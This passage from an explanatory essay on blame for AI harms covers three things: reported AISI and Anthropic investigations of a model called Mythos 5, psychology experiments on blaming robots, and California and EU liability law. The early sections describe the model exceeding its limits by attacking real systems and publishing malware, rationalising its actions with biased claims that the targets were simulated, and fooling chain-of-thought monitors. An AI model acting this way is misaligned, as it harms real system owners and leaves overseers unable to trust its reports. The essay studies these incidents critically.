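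The models' reasons for not attacking also differed. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The later models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. The later models may have better judgment, or may be better at recognising this kind of test.

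When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for answering no. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an automated character planted for the test, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another, in 34%, was that the exercise must be solvable, so the designers must have intended this route, which assumes what it was supposed to show. In 12% of responses, the model treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the year really was 2026.

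### Error, motive or uneven training

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". By this they mean reasoning that reaches a conclusion because the conclusion would make it acceptable to carry on with the task, and not because the evidence supports it. They have three main grounds for preferring this to plain error:

- Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.
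- Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have pointed the other way.
- The longer the model spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs, it judged that the new evidence pointed against any link to the test in 18 and favoured a link in only one.

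The second ground is weaker than it looks, because most of what an agent meets in a cyber test is simulated. A model with no motive could therefore expect the maintainer to be simulated too, and err towards that conclusion. The third ground is harder to explain without a motive, though a tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written might produce the same trend.

Further evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis, published in September 2026, of four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests run for the company. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In the September analysis, it withdrew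 that account and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

One of those incidents also involved Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that real computers installed. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from that point. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its belief about whether the internet was real made some difference in this case.

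The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier part of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. This shows that the model could read the evidence correctly. It doesn't prove a motive, because the copies also hadn't seen the false statement that everything was a simulation, which would affect even an unbiased reader.

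Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This is harder to explain as plain error, because a model that was simply mistaken should give the same answer whether or not outsiders would see it. Anthropic's readings of the model's activations also suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but the company calls this evidence weak.

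The other explanation, which Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, is that training models to avoid harm may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. That would explain why Mythos 5 answered that an attack was wrong and then carried it out. It would not explain why the bad arguments accumulated as the attack went on, but the two explanations are compatible. Training might teach a model to answer questions about harm correctly while also rewarding it for finishing tasks, which would favour reasoning that makes finishing seem acceptable.

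This account of the training is unconfirmed. AISI's investigators had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, and Anthropic, which had that information, found no single root cause. Anthropic did find examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the training tasks directly rewarding biased reasoning. More alignment training reduced the bias, which gives some support to the idea that the earlier training was insufficient.

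All these findings come from the organisation that ran the test or the company that made the model. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. Anthropic had also agreed to let METR investigate the four earlier incidents and speak to Anthropic staff. Neither review was complete when AISI and Anthropic published their analyses.

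### Three models, three explanations

Similar actions can have different causes, even in models from the same company, just as chess programs with different designs could all bring the queen out early. Anthropic's September analysis compared Mythos 5 with two other models.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and was reachable from the test network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistaken belief about permission did make a difference.

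An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped its attack at once. One run can't show whether it would do so reliably, and when the researchers reran the model from various points, it usually continued, so the stop may have been luck. The reruns weaken what would otherwise be good evidence that a false belief caused the attack.

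These differences matter for what kind of agent each model was. Opus 4.7 comes closest to the ordinary picture of an agent, which acts on its goals and beliefs and changes course when a belief changes. On List's account, that is evidence of agency. A mistake like this might partly excuse a person, but Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because the model hardly ever checked its assumption.

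If Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, its stated belief was more a result of pursuing the task than a cause of the attack. People do something similar when they avoid finding out what they would rather not know, and we often blame them for it. But training could produce the same pattern without any wish to avoid the truth, and neither investigation shows that the model has the capacity for moral thinking that List requires for responsibility.

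Uneven training weakens the case for treating the model as a single agent with settled beliefs. If it says the maintainer is real but acts as though that were false or irrelevant, there may be no fact about which it "really" believes, a possibility Dennett allowed for. Predicting the model would then work better with two descriptions, one of how it answers questions and one of how it behaves in the middle of a long task.

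### Who answered for it

The explanations the institutions chose affected which failures they acknowledged. As long as Anthropic thought its models had innocently mistaken real systems for simulated ones, it blamed the incidents mainly on how the tests were set up. Once it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, it also counted the incidents as failures of alignment, which is the developer's job.

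Anthropic's response to the AISI incident moved in the same direction. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed both sets of incidents to poor operational security as well as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the model's conduct in detail and, as quoted by Constantin, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

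AISI accepted part of the responsibility from the start, admitting that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. It had no live monitoring of the agents and noticed the problem only when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. It has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution.

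A model's motivated reasoning can also mislead the monitors that review it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after the event, they missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour.

Neither organisation treated Mythos 5 as accountable for what it had done. Both judged its conduct against a standard, but the remedies were changes that people would make to the design of tests and the training of later models. The Record reported that the incidents had also raised questions about liability, which neither organisation set out to answer.

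## Experiments on blame: what changes when a machine is described by its goals

Someone who reads in a newspaper that Mythos 5 pursued a task and reasoned in a biased way may be more willing than Anthropic or AISI to hold it accountable. When a machine is described as wanting something and knowing the risk, it may seem natural to blame the machine, and perhaps to blame the company behind it less. Psychologists study this by having participants read vignettes, which are short invented stories about a harmful act, and then rate how much each party was at fault.

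### How and why

Most acts have several true descriptions. A person who puts a key in a lock may also be securing the house. In the 1980s the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory to explain which description people choose. A low-level description covers how someone performs the act, and a high-level one covers why they do it or what effect it has. According to the theory, people prefer the high-level description while the act is going well and switch to the low-level one when it becomes difficult, such as when the key sticks.

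The high-level descriptions are close to what this debate calls goal-level explanations. The low-level descriptions are still much less detailed than an operation trace, since "putting a key in a lock" covers millions of muscle and nerve events.

In *What do I think you're doing?* (2006), Kozak, Marsh and Wegner linked these levels to how people attribute minds to others. In their first study, participants who identified another person's actions by their effects rather than their details also credited that person with more thought and intention. Both tendencies were stronger towards someone the participants liked and weaker towards someone who had suffered a misfortune. These are correlations, so they don't show whether a "why" description makes people see a mind or seeing a mind makes them prefer the "why" description.

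The correlation itself is doubtful. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers Hin and Feldman's 2021 repeat of the first study. They found a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.30 in the original, so one measure accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other, down from 9%. The original estimate was very imprecise, with a 90% interval from about 0.02 to 0.53, so a weak link may still exist.

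TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020) that people think about how an AI acts rather than why, because they assume it has no goals of its own. In their experiments, messages from an AI persuaded people more when they explained how to do something than when they explained why.

If people think of machines in "how" terms by default, and associate "why" terms with minds, then describing a machine by its goals should make them see it as more like a person and blame it more.

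### A robot that does not care

The most direct experiments on wording use a puzzle about side effects, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe made famous in 2003. The chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profits. Most people judge that he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme will help the environment and the chairman gives the same reply, but most people say he did not help it intentionally.

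*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven vignette experiments. The agent was a human or a humanoid robot, and its action turned out well or badly. Only some of the stories described the agent's mental states. Participants rated how intentional the action was and how much moral responsibility the agent had.

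| Story | Agent | Intention | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mental-state wording | Human | Higher for bad outcomes | Higher for bad outcomes |
| With mental-state wording | Robot | No difference | Higher for bad outcomes |
| Without it, and with a clearer responsibility question | Human | Higher for good outcomes | More praise for good outcomes than blame for bad ones |
| Without it, and with a clearer responsibility question | Robot | Higher for good outcomes | More praise for good outcomes than blame for bad ones |

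Participants held both agents more responsible when things went badly than when they went well if the story included the mental-state wording, and the pattern reversed if it didn't. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a culpable state of mind.

The experiments don't establish that goal-level wording makes people blame robots. The researchers removed the wording and clarified the responsibility question at the same time, so either change could have reversed the responsibility ratings. The clearer question also asked about praise and blame. Giving more praise for a good outcome than blame for a bad one may only show that people praise more readily than they blame.

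The intention ratings are better evidence because the clarification concerned the other question. They changed too, so the wording of the story probably affected how people judged intention. But it affected judgments of humans as well as robots.

Removing the mental-state wording also removes facts. Deleting the chairman's remark that he doesn't care about the environment, for example, removes his indifference to harm, which is a good reason to blame him. The new story therefore doesn't describe the same event at a lower level. A robot whose story contains no such attitude may seem like a better robot. The stories without mental states were not mechanical descriptions either, since they did not replace what they removed with circuits or calculations.

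O'Reilly also found that reading the original stories made participants more inclined to take Dennett's intentional stance towards the robot, which fits the prediction. But the effect on responsibility appeared only when participants had first read about a humanoid robot, not when they had first looked at pictures of one.

### What the robot knew

Other experiments keep the style of the story fixed and vary what the agent knows. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

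Knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent did. It explained about 22% of the variation in blame that other factors did not account for, while whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot explained about 4%. Participants also considered the act about equally wrong whichever agent did it.

Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute knowledge to robots seriously, rather than only in the loose sense in which a thermostat "knows" the room is cold. They asked participants how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people had been speaking loosely, they should have been reluctant to agree that the robot knew, without the quotation marks, but they were not.

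That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Participants had already read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating it. The results show that people don't object to the word "knows" being applied to a robot, and that blame varies closely with the word's use.

One odd exception was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, even though it behaved the same way in both cases. The difference was clear only when Jarvis knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has suffered, people want a human to answer for it and become less willing to blame the robot, but nobody has established that this is the reason.

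In a companion experiment with 347 participants, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* varied what the robot could understand. Every version of Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all of these concepts and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, which it had learned by, for example, associating distress with a low battery.

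Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. The added emotions made no difference. Yet participants judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases, so some apparently thought the simplest robot had done something wrong without being much to blame.

This pattern in the ratings makes sense, because a robot with no concept of human health can represent the number 20% without representing any danger to anyone. It is also evidence that people respond to what a machine can represent, and not only to whether a story contains words for mental states.

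Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated the company as more reckless, and its decision to use the robot as more wrong, when the robot was simple. But the difference in blame fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Participants also had good reason to judge the company more harshly in that case, because it had put a machine with no concept of human health in charge of a possible poison.

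### Who chose the goal and who chose the means

The robot in these farming stories already has its job. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who sets the goal and who decides how to reach it. In each version, a user talks to a widely used AI system, which then hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the first, the user orders the hacking. In the second, he asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In the third, he only mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the system concludes that money would increase its own influence.

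Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. British and American participants rated blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages.

| Version | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
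| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

In the first three versions, the AI does much the same thing to the bank, but people blame it far more when it chooses to hack than when it obeys an order. This supports the view that people blame a machine more when they hear that it decided something.

The second and third rows are more surprising. Philosophers such as Searle think it matters greatly whether a machine's goals are its own. Here the AI served the user's aim in one story and formed its own aim in the other, yet participants blamed it equally. They cared about who had chosen the illegal means. However, the second story already told participants that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision autonomously, so giving it a goal of its own in the third may have done little to make it seem more autonomous.

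People still treated the AI more leniently than a human in the same role. A human who obeyed an order to hack received 87, while an AI received 47. When the hacker chose to do it, the human received 94 and the AI 74. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, where both agents were human, participants blamed the later agent more than the earlier one, as one would expect if they assumed the later agent could have refused. But Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

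Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the human ordered the hacking, they gave similar estimates for the human and the AI, but blamed the human almost twice as much. They therefore appear to have judged intention or control as well as causation, two things that Halpern's definitions also separate.

A further experiment added the company that developed the system. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and had released it anyway, to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had not run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, at around 80 out of 100. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when he had only asked for money, but hardly changed those for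 the AI.

Participants could see the AI as a leading cause and still hold its developer to account, which is some comfort to anyone who worries that people will blame machines for what companies did. But the story described exactly what the developer had done wrong. In a real case that information may come out late or not at all, and until then people may know only about the AI and its user.

### Do people blame a machine less once they see how it works?

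Even if describing a system by its goals raises blame, there is little evidence that describing its machinery lowers it. Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti, whose work Stuart and Kneer review, gave people real cases in which AI systems had caused harm. People attributed more mind to a system and blamed it more when the account included information about its algorithm. This may be because an algorithm sounds like a way of thinking.

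Carro and Lagnado also divided their AI into a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the user had only asked for money, both parts still received about as much blame as the undivided system (70 for the language model and 79 for the tool, compared with 74), while blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

Carro and Lagnado report that the AI seemed less of a cause once they had divided it. But they compare the undivided system's score of 80 with the language model's 69, while the tool, which took the money, scored 78. They also recruited participants for the two experiments separately, and those who read about the divided system were on average about eight years older, which might explain part of any change.

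The story still described both parts' jobs in terms of purpose, such as interpreting and directing. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they hear about two agents instead of one, but not when they hear about weights and activations instead of agents.

*When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) compared humanoid robots that seemed to fail at a task for lack of effort with robots that seemed to lack the ability. People attributed more agency to the robots that seemed not to try, and held them somewhat more responsible. This result fits the prediction, because "it didn't try" is a goal-level explanation and "its arm can't reach" is closer to a mechanical one. But the two stories again differ in their facts, since a robot that can't reach something would fail however hard it tried.

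Bad acts do not always make a robot seem more like an agent. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional. Stuart and Kneer also review an experiment by Swiderska and Küster in which people were less willing to attribute mental states to a malevolent robot than to a benevolent one. People are similarly less willing to attribute mental states to cruel humans.

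The setting may explain some of these disagreements. People blame automated drivers more than human ones in some studies of car accidents, but in other studies, based on real incidents such as an automated account posting hate speech, they usually find the AI less at fault than a person. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a human pilot or an autonomous system that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both cases. They still rated the autonomous system's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, though many philosophers would expect people to find it absurd to hold such a system responsible.

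A better test of wording would give two groups the same facts in different vocabularies. One group might read that the Uber car's software had classified an object as "other" and set its predicted speed to zero, while the second might read that the car believed the woman was standing still. Both would read the same account of what the system could detect and what its engineers had decided. None of the experiments above does this, so the effect of goal-level wording alone is still unknown. They do show fairly clearly that people blame a machine more when they learn that it understood a risk or chose a harmful method.

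### "My brain made me do it"

Whether blame should shift when the description does is a separate question, because people's judgments can change without good reason. Research on human wrongdoing offers a comparison, since mechanical descriptions of people often work as excuses.

In *Explaining Away Responsibility* (2005), John Monterosso, Edward Royzman and Barry Schwartz asked people to judge wrongdoers whose behaviour had a known risk factor. The factor was either physiological, such as an imbalance in brain chemistry, or an experience, such as abuse in childhood. Participants excused wrongdoers more when the factor was physiological, even when both kinds predicted the behaviour equally well. They seemed to think that a physical cause acts automatically, without involving the person's character.

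Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran described to participants a world in which earlier events completely determine every decision (*Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, 2007). Some participants were told that those events were chemical reactions and neural processes, and others were told that they were thoughts, desires and plans. Participants who were told about thoughts, desires and plans were more willing to attribute free will and responsibility to people in that world, although decisions were just as determined in both descriptions.

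Nahmias thinks that many people who excuse the first group are making a mistake, which he and Dylan Murray later called bypassing. The mistaken reasoning goes like this:

1. If someone's beliefs and desires had no effect on what they did, they are not to blame.
2. Neural processes caused this person's action.
3. So this person's beliefs and desires had no effect on it, and they are not to blame.

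The first step is reasonable. If a seizure makes a man's arm jerk and break a window, he would have broken it whatever he believed or wanted, and nobody should blame him. The second step may be true of every human action. But the third doesn't follow, because the neural processes may be how the person weighed up what to do, in which case they didn't bypass the person's reasons. If the person had believed something different, their brain would have been in a different state and they might have acted differently.

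List's tests for a difference-making cause distinguish these cases. The man's wishes fail the first test, since his arm would have jerked without them. The intention of someone who throws a stone through the window passes both. A neuroscientist could describe either event entirely in terms of nerve cells, so a neural description alone doesn't show that the person has an excuse.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols disputed this diagnosis in 2013. They argued that people may first decide that nobody in a determined world is responsible, and only then infer that decisions there make no difference. Some philosophers hold that determinism rules out blame even when a person's reasons are fully effective, because the person did not ultimately choose those reasons. The bypassing argument doesn't refute that view, and shows only that people aren't excused merely because neurons caused their actions.

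### Does the argument carry over to machines?

Saying that a machine "was only multiplying matrices" doesn't show that its goals had nothing to do with what it did, just as saying "it was only neurons" doesn't show this for a person. The multiplication may be how the system's representations and aims had their effect. Lowering the value of the rook changed the chess program's move, and suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed the end of Claude's line of verse. In both cases, the goal worked through the mechanism.

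Sometimes that further evidence exists. The one-second timer in Uber's car suppressed braking regardless of how the software represented the danger during that second. This was a case of bypassing, and it is known from the log of operations. Mythos 5 is a stranger case, because its behaviour usually responded to a direct order to stop but bypassed what it had apparently recognised about harm.

The other half of the argument, that refuting an excuse restores blame, fails for machines. It usually works for humans because we already assume that an adult can understand moral reasons and act on them. We aren't entitled to assume the same of a chess program or a language model. If the machine's goals did make the difference, it meets causal control, one of List's three conditions for free will. But List also requires a capacity for moral thinking before anyone can hold it responsible.

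A person who carries out an attack knowing it will hurt someone is usually more to blame than one who doesn't know. With Mythos 5, the gap between what it answered and what it did may instead be evidence that it lacks the ability to be moved by such knowledge, which is one of the requirements for blame. The experiments on attributed knowledge suggest that many people would treat the two cases alike.

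The philosopher John Danaher has warned that manufacturers could exploit people's habits of blame to direct blame at the machines. Kneer and Christen distinguish such manipulation from honest mistakes, which can either excuse people who are at fault or condemn people who took every reasonable precaution. A company or a user might emphasise how autonomously the product decided. A company could also protect itself by describing the product as a mere tool, making the person who gave the instruction look like the only one who made a choice.

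If two true accounts describe the same event, the same people are at fault under both. Blame should shift only when an account adds a relevant fact, such as what someone knew, what they could have done, or whether their reasons affected the outcome.

A goal-level explanation often does add such a fact, but the fact is about the people involved rather than the machine. Suppose engineers learn that their agent keeps working on a task after someone orders it to stop. They can then expect it to resist orders to stop in situations they haven't tested, so they have less excuse if they give it open access to the internet. They might not have foreseen this resistance even with a complete list of the agent's multiplications.

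## Laws in California and the European Union: fault without an account of the machine's reasons

Courts often have to decide who should pay for a harm before anyone can explain why the machine behaved as it did. Investigators of Mythos 5 had complete transcripts but could not determine whether biased reasoning or uneven training caused its attack. Two recent laws let courts decide without that explanation. California's law removes one defence, and the European Union's makes it easier to win a claim about a machine that nobody fully understands.

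### The defence that California removed

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the company that trained a model, a firm that adapted it and a business that used it.

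The section defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition mentions objectives, but a court doesn't have to find out what they are, so a chess computer would probably qualify whether or not it really wants to keep its rook.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, reports no successful use of the defence before legislators acted and describes one failed attempt, from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him.

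The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system worked, even when it concerned causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence, and the final law expressly allows evidence on all three points.

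An operation trace or a goal-level explanation can therefore still help a defendant. A developer might use logs to show that an intruder with a stolen password caused the harm, or argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour. The second argument is close to the forbidden one, since a company could describe the same event as "the AI did it on its own" or as "we could not have foreseen it". But if the company argues that it could not have foreseen the event, the court has to look at what the company knew and what it tested.

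The law therefore leaves part of Matthias's responsibility gap open. Someone who sues for negligence must still prove that a person or company was careless, and if nobody was, that claim fails. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

### What the European directive changes

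The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does make it easier. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985. Member states must write its rules into their national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that first go on sale or into use after that date.

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage must be death, injury, harm to property or loss of data, excluding property used only for work and any data used for work. If a bank's AI wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can't use these rules, because they don't cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

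A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, so the unpredictability that worried Matthias does not excuse the manufacturer.

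### When a court may presume what nobody can prove

Proving that a neural network is defective could require an explanation that even its makers don't have. The directive partly addresses this through disclosure. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and can require that the evidence be presented in an "easily understandable manner". A manufacturer that delivered billions of unlabelled activations might not satisfy such an order.

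Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. According to the preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so a manufacturer can't avoid the presumption by leaving logging out. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

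The fourth paragraph of Article 10 covers cases where none of this is enough. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

1. Even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The claimant shows that the point is at least likely to be true.

The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and mentions claims that someone could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". Claimants must give arguments for why the difficulty is excessive, but they don't have to prove it or explain why the system makes the link hard to establish, since that would require the explanation they lack.

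The second condition still requires evidence. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and "likely" is a lower standard, though the directive does not put a number on it. If a court normally required 90% certainty and took "likely" to mean more than 50%, evidence that made a defect 60% probable would be enough under this paragraph but not otherwise.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions and can dispute that the difficulties are excessive. One of its separate defences is that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this doesn't apply if the defect is due to software that the manufacturer still controls, for example because it can send updates.

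Another, the development risk defence, applies if even the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. An AI company might argue that no existing tool could have found the flaw in the network's weights. That would probably not be enough, because tests of behaviour can reveal a flaw that nobody has located inside the network. For example, researchers discovered the maze network's preference for the corner by moving the cheese.

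### How far the member states have got

By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law to implement the directive, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Jones Day. Ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The law's proposed start date is 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline.

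Countries may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive's text except where it expressly allows this, but they already read it differently. Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof, although the preamble describes them as a way to avoid a reversal. The directive also does not define "excessive difficulties", so judges will mostly have to decide what that means. Finland plans to do without the development risk defence, as the directive permits, while Germany and Sweden intend to keep it.

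### One accident under both rules

Suppose a restaurant uses a delivery robot controlled by a trained neural network. One evening the robot leaves the cycle path, mounts the pavement and breaks the wrist of a pedestrian, Anna, who is looking at her phone. Engineers examine its logs but can't agree why. The robot may have mistaken Anna's dark coat for a shadow, or it may have detected her correctly and prioritised a fast delivery. The table compares a negligence claim in California with a claim under the directive.

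| Issue | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Anna can sue | The manufacturer and the restaurant | The manufacturer; the restaurant only under other national rules |
| What she must prove | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | A defect, harm and a causal link, with help from the presumptions |
| "The robot acted on its own" | Barred as a defence | Not among the listed exemptions |
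| The restaurant had neglected a sensor | The manufacturer can argue that the restaurant was at fault | Doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the robot was defective |
| Anna was not looking | Can reduce what she receives | Can reduce what she receives |
| No one could have known of the flaw | Evidence that the harm was not foreseeable | A defence, in countries that keep it |

In California, Anna needs evidence about what people did, such as complaints about earlier swerves that the manufacturer ignored. She doesn't have to show whether the robot made a mistake or had the wrong priorities. If the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly and the restaurant maintained it well, she may lose.

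In the European Union, she might first argue that a robot driving onto a pavement is an obvious malfunction. If the court disagrees, she can argue that the engineers' confusion makes proof excessively difficult, and then show that a defect is likely, perhaps because three other robots of the same model swerved at dusk. On either explanation of the swerve, the robot is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so the court need not choose between them.

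The manufacturer could still use the robot's reason for swerving in its defence. Suppose a child had run in front of the robot, and the manufacturer's engineers find that when they remove the child from the recorded sensor data and rerun the network, the robot stays on the path. That would be evidence that the robot swerved to avoid the child, which might rebut the presumption of a defect. So the manufacturer, which knows far more about the machine than Anna does, has a good reason to try to explain it, even though the directive doesn't require her to.

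### Where the fault goes when the machine is off the list

Neither law gives the robot a share of the fault, but a jury may think it deserves one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-phase experiment on what happens to that share. The 199 participants, recruited in the United States to act as jurors, learned when a party is legally at fault. Each then judged two of four stories about unintended harm, such as an AI agent deleting a business's data.

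1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. Participants learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
3. Participants learned rules that turn shares of fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

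Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another said the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it, but still gave it 35%. Blaming the AI was at most weakly related to how much planning, self-control or feeling participants attributed to the AI systems they used in daily life.

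In the second phase, participants often shifted part of the AI's fault to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues found this shift in either 73% or 27% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on what they compared those answers with. Three participants who gave identical answers in the first phase illustrate why the two figures differ so much.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
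|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, phase 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, phase 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole 15% to the company. The second scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, so the company went from 40 out of 85 to 47 out of 100. If the first participant's answer is the right baseline, the second participant moved 8 points to the victim and the user, but if proportional scaling is, only the third participant shifted fault. Answers like the second participant's count towards the 73% (71 of 97 answers) but not towards the 27% (26 of 95).

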